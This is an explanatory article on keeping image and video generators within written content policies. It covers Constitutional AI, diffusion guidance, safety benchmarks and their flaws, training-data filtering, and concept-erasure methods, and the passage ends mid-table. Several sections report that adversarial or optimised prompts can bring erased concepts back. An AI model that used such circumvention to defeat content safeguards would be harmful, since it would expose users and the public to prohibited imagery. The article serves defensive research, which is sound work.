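# Principle-guided safety for image and video generators that cannot easily critique their own outputs

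## What does critique-and-revise require, and why do most image generators lack it?

Text-to-image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E, are machine-learning systems that turn a written prompt into a picture. Video generators turn prompts into short clips. Developers train image generators on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. These collections often contain pornography, gore and hateful material, so the generators can produce such material too, sometimes when the prompt does not ask for it. Companies that offer image generation therefore publish content policies that state in ordinary language what the pictures may show. Principle-guided safety is the effort to make a generator's output follow such written rules.

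Language models can learn to follow written rules through critique-and-revise, in which the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a rule and rewrites it. Most image generators cannot do this. Their developers instead remove unwanted concepts from the model, steer the picture while it forms, put filters around the generator, or use a second model as the critic.

### Constitutional AI

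The best-known version of critique-and-revise comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. Human guidance about harm came from a handful of worked examples and a "constitution" of short written principles (sixteen for each of two training stages).

The first stage starts from a model that has learned only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then instruct the model, in the same conversation, to identify how its last response was harmful, unethical or illegal. It answers that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They then ask for a rewrite, and the model advises against the idea. Bai and colleagues ran this cycle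 four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. They then trained a fresh pretrained model on the prompts paired with the revised answers, adding ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful. This training data leaves out the critiques, so the new model learns to give the better answer directly.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Usually the score reflects people's choices between pairs of answers. Here a language model made the choices about harm. The assistant from the first stage wrote two answers to a prompt. A feedback model received the conversation, one principle and the two answers marked A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. From those probabilities, mixed with human comparisons about helpfulness, they trained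 a preference model, which assigns a score to any answer, and the assistant then trained against that score. Crowdworkers judged the result less harmful than an assistant trained on human feedback about harm. (They had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, which probably helped the new method.)

The feedback model was separate from the assistant, so even in the original method some of the judging happened outside the model being trained. Written critiques helped small models, but large ones did about as well when Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision. The critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated, and they kept them mainly to make the reasoning easier to inspect. The first stage does need a revision step that uses both the earlier answer and a rule.

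### The same loop for a picture

Suppose an image service allows pictures of war but prohibits graphic injury, such as open wounds or severed limbs. A user asks for an oil painting of a battlefield with fallen soldiers in the foreground. The policy allows this request, but a generator that has learned from battle paintings and film stills may still put an open wound on one of the soldiers.

Critique-and-revise assumes that one model can read its own output, judge it against a written rule, and produce a corrected version. To follow the wifi example, the generator would have to look at the finished painting, recognize that the wound breaks the rule while the smoke, the horses and the bodies do not, and paint the wounded soldier again without the wound.

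A language model has all three because its input and output are both text. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own. A draft, a critique and a revision can therefore follow one another in a single text. Bai and colleagues ran the loop by adding instructions to the end of the conversation, but the model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so they also had to show it examples of each.

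### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many of the best-known image generators are diffusion models. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adds noise to real images and a network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. People often use the term "diffusion model" loosely to include flow-matching models, which also turn noise into images but differ in what the network predicts at each step.

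Stable Diffusion follows a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computation. They first train an encoder network that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent image, and a decoder network that turns a latent image back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. All the noising and denoising takes place on this grid.

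For each training example, the procedure compresses a captioned image, picks a step number $t$ at random and adds a corresponding amount of random noise $\epsilon$, which gives a noisy latent image $x$. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, $c$. The denoising network receives $x$, $t$ and $c$ and outputs its estimate of the noise, $e(x,c)$. (The step number is an input too, but formulas usually leave it out.) Training minimises the average squared error

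$$\|\epsilon - e(x,c)\|^2.$$

The caption influences the noise estimate through cross-attention. At several layers, the network weights the caption's vectors by their relevance to each position in the grid and mixes them into that position. During generation, the text encoder processes the prompt once, and a random grid serves as the starting latent image. The network estimates the noise in the grid, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and these two steps repeat on the slightly cleaner grid, typically for about fifty rounds. The decoder then converts the final grid into pixels in one pass.

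Left at that, the picture often follows the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed. During training they delete the caption from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a description. During generation the network makes both estimates at every step, and the program combines them:

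$$e = e(x) + w\,[\,e(x,c) - e(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the current noisy latent image, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $e(x,c)$ is the noise estimate with the prompt, $e(x)$ is the estimate with an empty prompt, $w$ is the guidance strength, and $e$ is the combined estimate that the program uses. The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the estimate. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that the prompt has no effect when $w=0$, the formula gives the ordinary estimate $e(x,c)$ when $w=1$, and it overshoots that estimate when $w$ is above 1. If the two estimates for some position are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then $w=7.5$, a common setting, gives $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.1 = 0.95$. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)\,e(x,c) - w\,e(x)$, so their $w$ is smaller by one for the same result.

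### Where a criticism would have to go

Nothing in this procedure produces or receives a comment on a picture. The denoising network outputs a grid of noise estimates, not words. The process ends when the decoder produces the pixels, and the next request starts from fresh noise, so no part of the system takes the finished painting as input. The text input accepts words, but the network has learned to treat them as a description of the picture it should make. It would therefore treat the criticism "The soldier on the left has an open wound" as a description of a painting that should include the wound.

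A user could try to write the criticism as an exclusion, such as "a battlefield at dusk, no blood". This tends to fail in generators that use the text encoder from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. CLIP-style models typically give "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly the same vector, according to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that they often scored far below chance on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was a negated sentence. *Know "No" Better* (2025) attributes the problem to CLIP's training captions, which seldom contain negation and often fit the image badly when they do. Putting a retrained encoder into image generators improved their handling of "no" and "without", so this weakness is repairable, but the generator still has no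 information about the image it has just made.

A diffusion model does contain something like judgement. Ho and Salimans note that the bracketed term in the guidance formula resembles the gradient of a hidden classifier that measures how well the noisy image fits the text. (With perfect estimates it would be exactly that gradient, up to scaling, but a real network's estimates generally don't give the gradient of any classifier.) A model that has learned what "blood" looks like can therefore provide, at each step, a direction that leads to more blood, and steering methods use this. But a direction in the latent grid is not a decision about whether the image is acceptable, and a rule such as "war is allowed, open wounds are not" can only be added as more caption text.

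Revision is the easiest ability to add. Some diffusion models, such as Qwen-Image-Edit, can edit an existing picture when given an instruction. Such a model may competently remove a wound when told to, but a person or another model has to find the wound first.

### Generators with a channel for criticism

Autoregressive image generators work more like language models. They represent a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary and predict each piece of the sequence from the ones before it. Some recent ones, including the type that *ScaleErasure* (2026) studies, predict a whole coarse picture first and then finer and finer versions. Since words are tokens too, one network can in principle handle both text and images, and keep a finished picture in its context as a chatbot keeps a draft answer. But a network trained only to continue a prompt with image tokens cannot write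 a critique, even though its architecture would allow one.

Unified models are trained to both interpret and generate images within one network. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that use discrete tokens for everything, models that use separate visual encoders for interpreting and generating images, and models that join a text-producing part to a diffusion or flow-matching part. BAGEL, the open model the paper builds on, belongs to the last group. It has one output head for text and another for images, and the components for the two tasks share attention. A plain diffusion model lacks this connection. However, BAGEL does not natively alternate between text and images in one pass, so an external program has to feed each image and comment back in as a new turn.

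The ability to read pictures does not by itself make a generator safe. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) switched off all external safeguards and gave unsafe prompts to two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo version, and five unified models, which can also read images. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, an automatic classifier flagged on average 28% and 20% of the diffusion models' images, against 30% to 61% for the unified models. Part of the explanation is that the diffusion models more often failed to depict what the prompt described. On fifty convoluted prompts from the forum 4chan, they produced garbled pictures or pictures of lettering 80% and 66% of the time, while the unified models did so at most 4.5% of the time. The classifier passed 99.4% of the garbled images as safe. Fifty prompts from one source cannot show how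 much of the wider gap comes from these failures, but they do show that a generator can score well on safety because it misunderstood the prompt.

### How researchers measure safety and quality

Much of the evidence on image safety comes from a few standard tests. Researchers typically apply a defence to a generator, run a fixed list of risky prompts, and count how many pictures an automatic detector flags. They then run harmless prompts to check that the pictures still match their descriptions and look good. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), an early work on concept erasure (changing a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept), used the I2P prompts, the NudeNet detector, CLIP score and FID, a combination that many later papers share.

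*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 distinct prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The prompts were found by searching 26 keywords in Lexica, a public collection of prompts that people had given to Stable Diffusion. An automatic text rating classed only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, yet 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the full set triggered a detector, and 43% did in the violence category. This is good evidence that blocking a list of banned words is not enough to prevent inappropriate images.

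I2P's main weakness is that most of its prompts do not reliably produce risky images. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 32% of images from I2P prompts were risky, compared with 74% for its own hand-screened set. Schramowski and colleagues reported 39% but acknowledged a fair number of false alarms, so the two figures may not disagree. A defence that reduces the count on I2P has therefore faced fewer hard cases than the set's 4,703 prompts suggest. *PromptGuard* (2025) also reports wrongly labelled prompts. Like most such sets, I2P contains only risky prompts, as *InGuard* (2026) notes, and it records how often risk appears but not how severe it is. This is a serious gap for the battlefield policy, because such a test treats a blood spatter and a severed limb alike and cannot reveal over-blocking, the refusal or alteration of pictures that the policy allows.

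NudeNet detects body parts in an image and gives each detection a confidence score. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) calls it the standard evaluator in the erasure literature but uses a different one as its main measure. NudeNet's main problem is false alarms, which seem to be worse on newer generators. *TEA* (2026) reports that, on one set of adversarial prompts (prompts designed to slip past defences), NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures from the unmodified generator FLUX.1-dev, while LlavaGuard, a safety classifier that rates the whole image, flagged 11.5%. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 pictures in which the paper's stricter check found no recognisable explicit anatomy, though that check missed four of nineteen true cases in a trial. NudeNet also misses some nudes, even easily recognisable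 ones, according to the hand-checked test in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025).

Papers also differ in what they count as a detection. *ScaleErasure* lists 1,042 detections for its unmodified generator on I2P, of which 485 are armpits and 303 are buttocks, anus, genitals or female breasts. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure* counts only four kinds of exposed body part and requires a confidence of 0.7, while *VisualErase* uses a threshold of 0.45 and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8. NudeNet percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare. NudeNet is no use for detecting graphic injury, so researchers use general classifiers such as Q16, which Schramowski and colleagues say tends to flag unobjectionable images.

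CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP converts the picture and the text into one vector each, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the measure for judging captions, multiplying the cosine by 2.5 and setting negative values to zero. Papers on image generation often multiply it by 100 instead, which gives unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 a score of about 31. The measure's main defect is that CLIP treats a sentence much like a bag of words. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) notes that CLIP tends to confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. On Winoground, which tests whether two images can be matched to two similar captions, CLIP score succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people. It would probably give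 about the same score to an officer kneeling over a fallen soldier and a soldier kneeling over a fallen officer. The 2024 paper proposes asking a question-answering model whether the image shows the text and using the probability of "yes" as the score, which is a small step towards a critic.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image classifier, Inception-v3, turns every picture into 2,048 numbers. One then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those numbers for the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$), and

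$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance is supposed to be better. The formula treats the image features as normally distributed, which those of real image sets typically are not. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) gives a case where the distance is zero for distributions that differ. Estimates from small samples are also biased, as *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) discusses.

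The choice of real pictures to compare against is a worse problem for safety research. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50. More steps generally improve the pictures, and FID improved too when measured against collections of faces, but it got worse when measured against COCO, a broad collection of everyday scenes. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* and many of its successors use COCO, so a small rise or fall in FID after a safety intervention is weak evidence about whether the intervention did any damage. FID also describes thousands of pictures at once, so it cannot show whether one repaired painting of a battlefield is still good.

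## How can a harmful concept be kept out of a model, or removed from it?

A developer who does not want a generator to produce pictures of open wounds can delete such pictures from the training data, or alter the trained model so that prompts no longer produce them.

### Filtering the training data

A data filter discards captioned training images that show an unwanted concept. According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), whoever builds one has to choose which concepts to remove, how to define and detect each one, and which parts of the generator to train from scratch on the remaining data. The last choice is easy to overlook, but many generators use a text encoder that someone else trained on unfiltered web data.

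The weak point of filtering training data is detecting the harmful images. A caption search finds only what the captions mention, so it can miss a photograph of a field hospital labelled "Normandy, June 1944". A classifier checks the image itself but also misses some cases, and a stricter threshold discards more harmless pictures. The extreme solution is to drop a whole category, as OpenAI did when it removed all images of people from the training data for GLIDE, an early generator. That prevents harmful pictures of people, but it would also prevent the model from including soldiers in the battlefield painting.

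Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, is the best-known attempt at a narrower filter. Its developers started with a collection of five billion images, removed those that a classifier scored as probably pornographic, and trained a new model on the rest. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports that this training took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the I2P prompts, version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417. Users also complained that the pictures had got worse, though the filter may not be the cause, because version 2.0 also used a different text encoder.

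*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what filtering can do because it reports a controlled experiment. The researchers trained the same generator on collections that differed only in size (100,000 to 8 million images) and in the share of unsafe images (0% to 9.6%), then had four safety classifiers check 10,000 pictures from each model. How often a model produced unsafe pictures depended on the share of unsafe training images, not their absolute number. Filtering had no measurable effect on picture quality or on how well pictures matched their prompts, which is some reason to doubt the complaints about version 2.0. But even after the researchers removed every training image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe, or 23.1% when they trained on real photographs instead of synthetic images.

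Some of that remainder may be false alarms. A more worrying explanation is that a model can assemble a harmful picture from parts of harmless ones, which is how *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) explains the limits of retraining. A generator trained on images of skin, red paint and torn cloth has most of what it needs to depict a wound. Friedrich and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning on entirely safe data undid part of the benefit, raising unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points.

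Filtering is a poor way to respond to problems that appear after release, because every change in the policy requires another full training run. It also discards whatever else the model could have learned from the deleted images. *Pristine Models* (2026) proposes keeping the unsafe images and training the model so that what it learns from them separates into a part to retain and a part that can be removed. In tests on ImageNet and on CC12M, a larger web collection, this method suppressed the chosen concepts while keeping much of the benefit of the full data. It must be applied during the original training, so it cannot be used on a model that already exists.

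### Fine-tuning the denoiser

Concept erasure removes a concept from a generator that has already been trained. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* introduces Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only a short name for the concept and no pictures. ESD uses classifier-free guidance in reverse to steer the model away from the concept.

The procedure keeps a frozen copy of the original denoising network and trains a second copy. The copy in training partly denoises an image from a prompt naming the concept, such as "open wound". The frozen network then estimates the noise in this half-finished image twice, with the prompt and without it. From these two estimates the program computes a target for the new network:

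$$e_{\text{new}}(x,c)\;\leftarrow\;e_{\text{old}}(x)-\eta\,[\,e_{\text{old}}(x,c)-e_{\text{old}}(x)\,]$$

The bracketed term is the same as in the guidance formula, but here it is subtracted, with strength $\eta$. Each of the 1,000 training steps adjusts the new network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target.

In the earlier example, the estimate was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, so with $\eta=1$ the target is $0.2-0.1=0.1$. If someone later uses the edited model with the usual guidance strength of 7.5, and the estimate without a prompt is still 0.2, the combined estimate is $0.2+7.5\times(0.1-0.2)=-0.55$. The original model gave 0.95, so asking for a wound now pushes the picture away from wounds instead of toward them.

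The effect of erasure training depends on which weights it changes. If it changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, the erasure applies mainly when the prompt names the concept. This suits an artist's style, because erasing "Van Gogh" this way left other painters' styles nearly unchanged. Changing the other layers instead removes the concept even from pictures whose prompts never mention it. This suits nudity, but erasing Van Gogh this way also removed features from other artists' styles.

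Stronger erasure also does more damage to pictures of unrelated objects. With $\eta=1$, ESD removed 83% of the nudity on I2P and lowered a classifier's accuracy on those pictures by 7%. With $\eta=10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. Whole categories of object were harder to erase. After ESD erased "church", the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, since the model had sometimes removed only the crosses.

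### Editing cross-attention with one calculation

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Each cross-attention layer contains two matrices that act on the caption's vectors. One turns a word's vector into a "key", which determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and the other turns it into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only these matrices, so that an unwanted word produces the key and value of a harmless one.

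Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be one of the matrices and $W$ its replacement. The developer supplies a list $E$ of concepts to erase, each with a vector $c_i$ and a destination $c_i^*$, and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, with vectors $c_j$. The new matrix should minimise

$$\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\|^2 .$$

The first sum penalises erased words that fail to land on their destinations, and the second penalises preserved words that move. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

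$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}W_{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{T}+\sum_{j\in P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that later versions therefore add a term to guarantee that the inverse exists.

An example with two numbers per word shows where the side effects come from. Suppose the old matrix leaves vectors as they are, "wound" is $(1,0)$ and "uniform" is $(0,1)$. The developer wants to erase "wound", sends it to "uniform", and puts "uniform" on the preserve list. The second bracket is then the identity matrix, and

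$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This does what the developer asked, moving "wound" to $(0,1)$ and leaving "uniform" at $(0,1)$. "Bandage" is on neither list, but bandages and wounds tend to appear together, so let its vector be $(0.8,0.6)$. The new matrix sends it to $(0,1.4)$, and a prompt for a bandaged soldier will probably produce a soldier in a very conspicuous uniform. "Bandage" moves 80% as far as "wound" because its component in the direction of "wound" is 0.8. The matrix acts on directions rather than individual words, so an edit that moves "wound" also moves every word that points partly in the same direction.

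The obvious remedy is to put "bandage" on the preserve list. The calculation then gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.32&0.24\\0.68&0.76\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Bandage" goes to $(0.4,1.0)$, half the previous shift. But "wound" now goes to $(0.32,0.68)$, keeping about a third of its old component, and "uniform" moves to $(0.24,0.76)$. The formula cannot meet all three demands in two dimensions, so it spreads the error among them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768 numbers per word, which leaves far more room, though a long list eventually uses that up too. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 100 artists' styles, while preserving the rest of a list of 1,000, with little harm to ordinary pictures. When they erased 500, the CLIP score dropped from 31.3 to 21.1 and the pictures were badly degraded.

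In the first version of the example, the distance a neighbouring word moves is its overlap with "wound" multiplied by the distance from "wound" to its destination. A nearer destination should therefore do less damage, and experiments with real models support this. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) erased ten concepts, varying only the destination. Distant, unrelated destinations suppressed the erased concept strongly but did the most damage, with much greater effects on concepts close to the erased one than on random ones. Destinations that overlapped with the concept did less damage but left more of it in place. The best compromise was a sibling, meaning something in the same category that cannot be the same thing, such as another breed of dog in place of a corgi.

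### Erasing a hundred concepts

A company that wants to block pictures of real people may need to remove hundreds of names. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified a reason why erasing a name is not enough. A text encoder mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's vector. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's vector, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

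MACE therefore begins with the words around the concept's name. To erase "airplane", for example, a closed-form edit much like UCE's gives the other words in the prompt the keys and values they would have if "sky" replaced "airplane". MACE then trains a LoRA, a small low-rank correction to a weight matrix, for each concept. The original model draws eight pictures of the concept, a segmentation model outlines it in each, and training reduces the influence of the concept's name inside the outline. Most of this training uses the later denoising steps, because early steps produce a vague figure that could become anyone, and changing them to erase Bill Clinton might also spoil pictures of Bill Murray. Finally, another least-squares calculation merges the LoRAs into a single set of weights.

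With 100 celebrities erased, a face recogniser identified them in 4.3% of pictures, down from 96.5%. It identified 100 other celebrities in 84.6% of their pictures, down from 93.9%. Averaging the add-ons and training evenly across all steps reduced recognition of the other celebrities to 32%. Better merging raised it to 62%, and concentrating training on later steps raised it to 84.6%. The balance between erasing and preserving still got worse as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an obstacle to erasing thousands.

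In the same paper's nudity test on I2P, NudeNet made 743 detections for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 586 for version 2.1, whose developers had loosened the data filter. UCE reduced the number to 182, the stronger form of ESD to 123, and MACE to 111. The methods that removed more nudity also had lower CLIP scores on harmless captions, at 30.9 for UCE, 30.2 for ESD and 29.4 for MACE, against 31.3 for the original model.

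### Changing the text encoder

Another option is to leave the denoising network alone and change its input. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, retrained CLIP to give a harmful sentence nearly the same vector as a cleaned-up version of it. To build matched pairs, they had a language model add harmful content from twenty categories to ordinary captions, and an image generator illustrate the results. They trained on 165,000 sets of safe and unsafe captions and pictures, using a loss that moved each unsafe item's vector towards that of its safe partner and kept the safe items' vectors in place.

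With the new encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P, and from 26.2% to 3.6% on prompts made like the training captions. This suggests that the encoder learned to recognise harm inserted into a plain caption much better than the indirect wording of real users. Retraining an encoder can also damage its general abilities. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this damage to forcing each unsafe item towards one fixed partner. Moving each item towards its closest safe alternative instead recovered up to 8 percentage points of image classification accuracy, which is consistent with the experiments on destinations for erased words.

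SafeText drops the partners altogether. Hu and colleagues took 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from a prompt-sharing site and trained the encoder to minimise

$$\underset{\text{safe } p}{\text{average}}\;\|\tau_{\text{new}}(p)-\tau_{\text{old}}(p)\|\;+\;\lambda\;\underset{\text{unsafe } q}{\text{average}}\;|\cos(\tau_{\text{new}}(q),\tau_{\text{old}}(q))| ,$$

where $\tau_{\text{old}}$ and $\tau_{\text{new}}$ are the encoder before and after training, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, weighs safety against fidelity. The first term keeps safe prompts where they were. The second is smallest when an unsafe prompt's new vector is at right angles to its old one. Nothing in the formula says where an unsafe prompt should end up, only that it should point somewhere else.

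SafeText has the best reported results of any method here. It removed 98.7% to 99.4% of exposed body parts on four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts, and 98.4% to 100% on prompts from three automated attacks. On the ordinary sets, Stable Diffusion 2.1 removed 64% to 78% and MACE removed 89% to 91%. SafeText also changed pictures from safe prompts very little. On LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is zero for identical pictures, it scored at most 0.218, while the six other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.67. On five other generators, SafeText removed at least 90% of exposed body parts.

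Hu and colleagues' evidence is limited. They trained and tested only on sexual content, so their results don't show how well the method handles injuries. Two of the three attacks targeted a stand-in encoder instead of the modified one. LPIPS also gives better scores to methods that reproduce the original picture, which favours those that leave the denoising network untouched. This is particularly unfair to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained separately and would draw a different picture from the same prompt even if nothing were wrong with it.

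### Reference images and newer generators

These erasure methods all identify a concept by words, but the chosen words can miss other ways of describing it. A model trained to forget "gun" may still draw one when prompted for a futuristic plasma rifle. Some researchers have therefore added example pictures to the training, but this can also suppress objects that look similar. Guns and cameras, for example, are both dark, compact objects that people hold up in front of them. After Co-Erasing, an image-guided method, removed guns from a model, only 40% of requests for a camera produced one, compared with 93% in the original model.

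Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, tried to get the wider coverage without this loss, using a method called TICoE. A language model writes many descriptions of the concept, and TICoE trains on random blends of them so that the erasure also covers the space between phrasings. It combines these with pictures of the concept. An added network processes the pictures at several scales so that training can separate the gun from features it shares with other objects. The training target is the same as ESD's. After erasure with TICoE, prompts optimised to bring guns back succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 20% for ESD and 36% for UCE. With TICoE, 92% of camera requests still worked. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, which are all old models now.

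Newer generators need different edits. FLUX, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, processes the words and the image together in shared attention layers, so it has no separate cross-attention layers for UCE to edit. It also reads the prompt through two encoders, CLIP and T5. ESD can still be adapted, because its target requires only one prediction with the prompt and one without. *GEM* (2026) adapted it by training selected attention matrices instead, but had to tune the amount of training to the concept, from 100 rounds for a celebrity to 500 for nudity or "bloody gore". *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) therefore seems to overstate the problem when it calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3, which has a similar design to FLUX. Other older methods did not run on these models.

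An edit to the text encoder transfers to other models more easily, but it only partly removes the concept there. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) replaced FLUX's CLIP encoder with an edited one and cut nudity by nearly half, with no loss in CLIP score. FLUX's T5 encoder still received the full prompt, which probably explains much of the nudity that remained.

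Researchers have also designed methods specifically for the new architectures. *EraseAnything++* (2026) covers FLUX and a video generator, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in flow-matching models as a reinforcement learning problem. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replaced a narrow layer that connects the text encoder to the rest of the network in FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the autoregressive generator Infinity. They trained the new layer to give the same output as the old one, but it first breaks the text into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then disabled the features that respond to a concept. On FLUX, this beat earlier methods at removing artistic styles by up to 21 percentage points. They tested styles and objects, not violence or nudity. They describe the edit as permanent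 even when users have the weights, because there is no add-on to detach, but the original FLUX weights are public, so anyone can put the old layer back.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

In Constitutional AI, a principle is a sentence that a model applies to a particular answer. To remove concepts from an image or video generator, the principle must first be turned into a list of concepts. Gandikota and colleagues used a list of about twenty terms that includes "violence", "suffering", "blood" and "weapons", as did Poppi and colleagues. A service that allows pictures of war but prohibits graphic injury could not use that list, because it would remove most of the battlefield along with the wounds. A shorter list, with "open wound" and "severed limb" to erase and "soldier", "smoke" and "bandage" to preserve, would suit that service better but would need constant additions. Han, Ge and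 colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, argue that no such list can stay complete because new unwanted concepts appear unpredictably, so they instead remove concepts from each prompt as it arrives.

Exceptions are harder still. If a policy permits wounds in first-aid manuals, whether a wound is acceptable depends on the purpose of the picture, but an edit to the weights applies to every user and every prompt. The developer can add "first-aid diagram" to the preserve list, but the formula will treat it as one more vector to keep unchanged, which somewhat weakens the erasure of "wound". The calculation doesn't include the reason for the rule. If the rule is meant to spare viewers a shock, a wax anatomical model with an open chest is a borderline case. An edited model will draw it or distort it depending on how close the prompt's words are to "wound".

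## Does an erased concept stay erased, and what else is lost?

When an edited generator no longer paints an open wound on request, the edit may have removed the model's ability to depict wounds, or it may only have cut the link between the word "wound" and that ability. UCE probably cuts the link, since it changes what a word's vector maps to and leaves most of the network unchanged. If the ability remains, a request that doesn't rely on the word, such as an uploaded picture, could still produce a wound.

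The usual test cannot distinguish between these. Researchers prompt the edited model with the concept's name and check that the concept is missing from the picture. But Lu, Kriplani and colleagues point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) that a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a string of random letters. A painting without wounds may only mean that the word "wound" no longer has meaning for the model.

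### Looking for what remains

Lu and colleagues (a different team from MACE's) erased ten kinds of object and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring each concept back without changing the weights. In some tests, they searched for an input that still produced the concept, such as a new "word" learned from example pictures. In others, they gave the edited model visual context, either a picture with a piece missing or one that the original model had begun. In another, they added random noise during generation so that the process explored more possibilities.

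They compared seven methods, including UCE and two versions of ESD. RECE repeats an edit like UCE's on whatever vectors still produce the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then changes the original's weights by the same amount in the opposite direction. STEREO trains against inputs that an automated search has found. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept or, in the last column, an unrelated concept that the prompt asked for.

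| Method | Concept's name | Learned "word" | Picture begun by the original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
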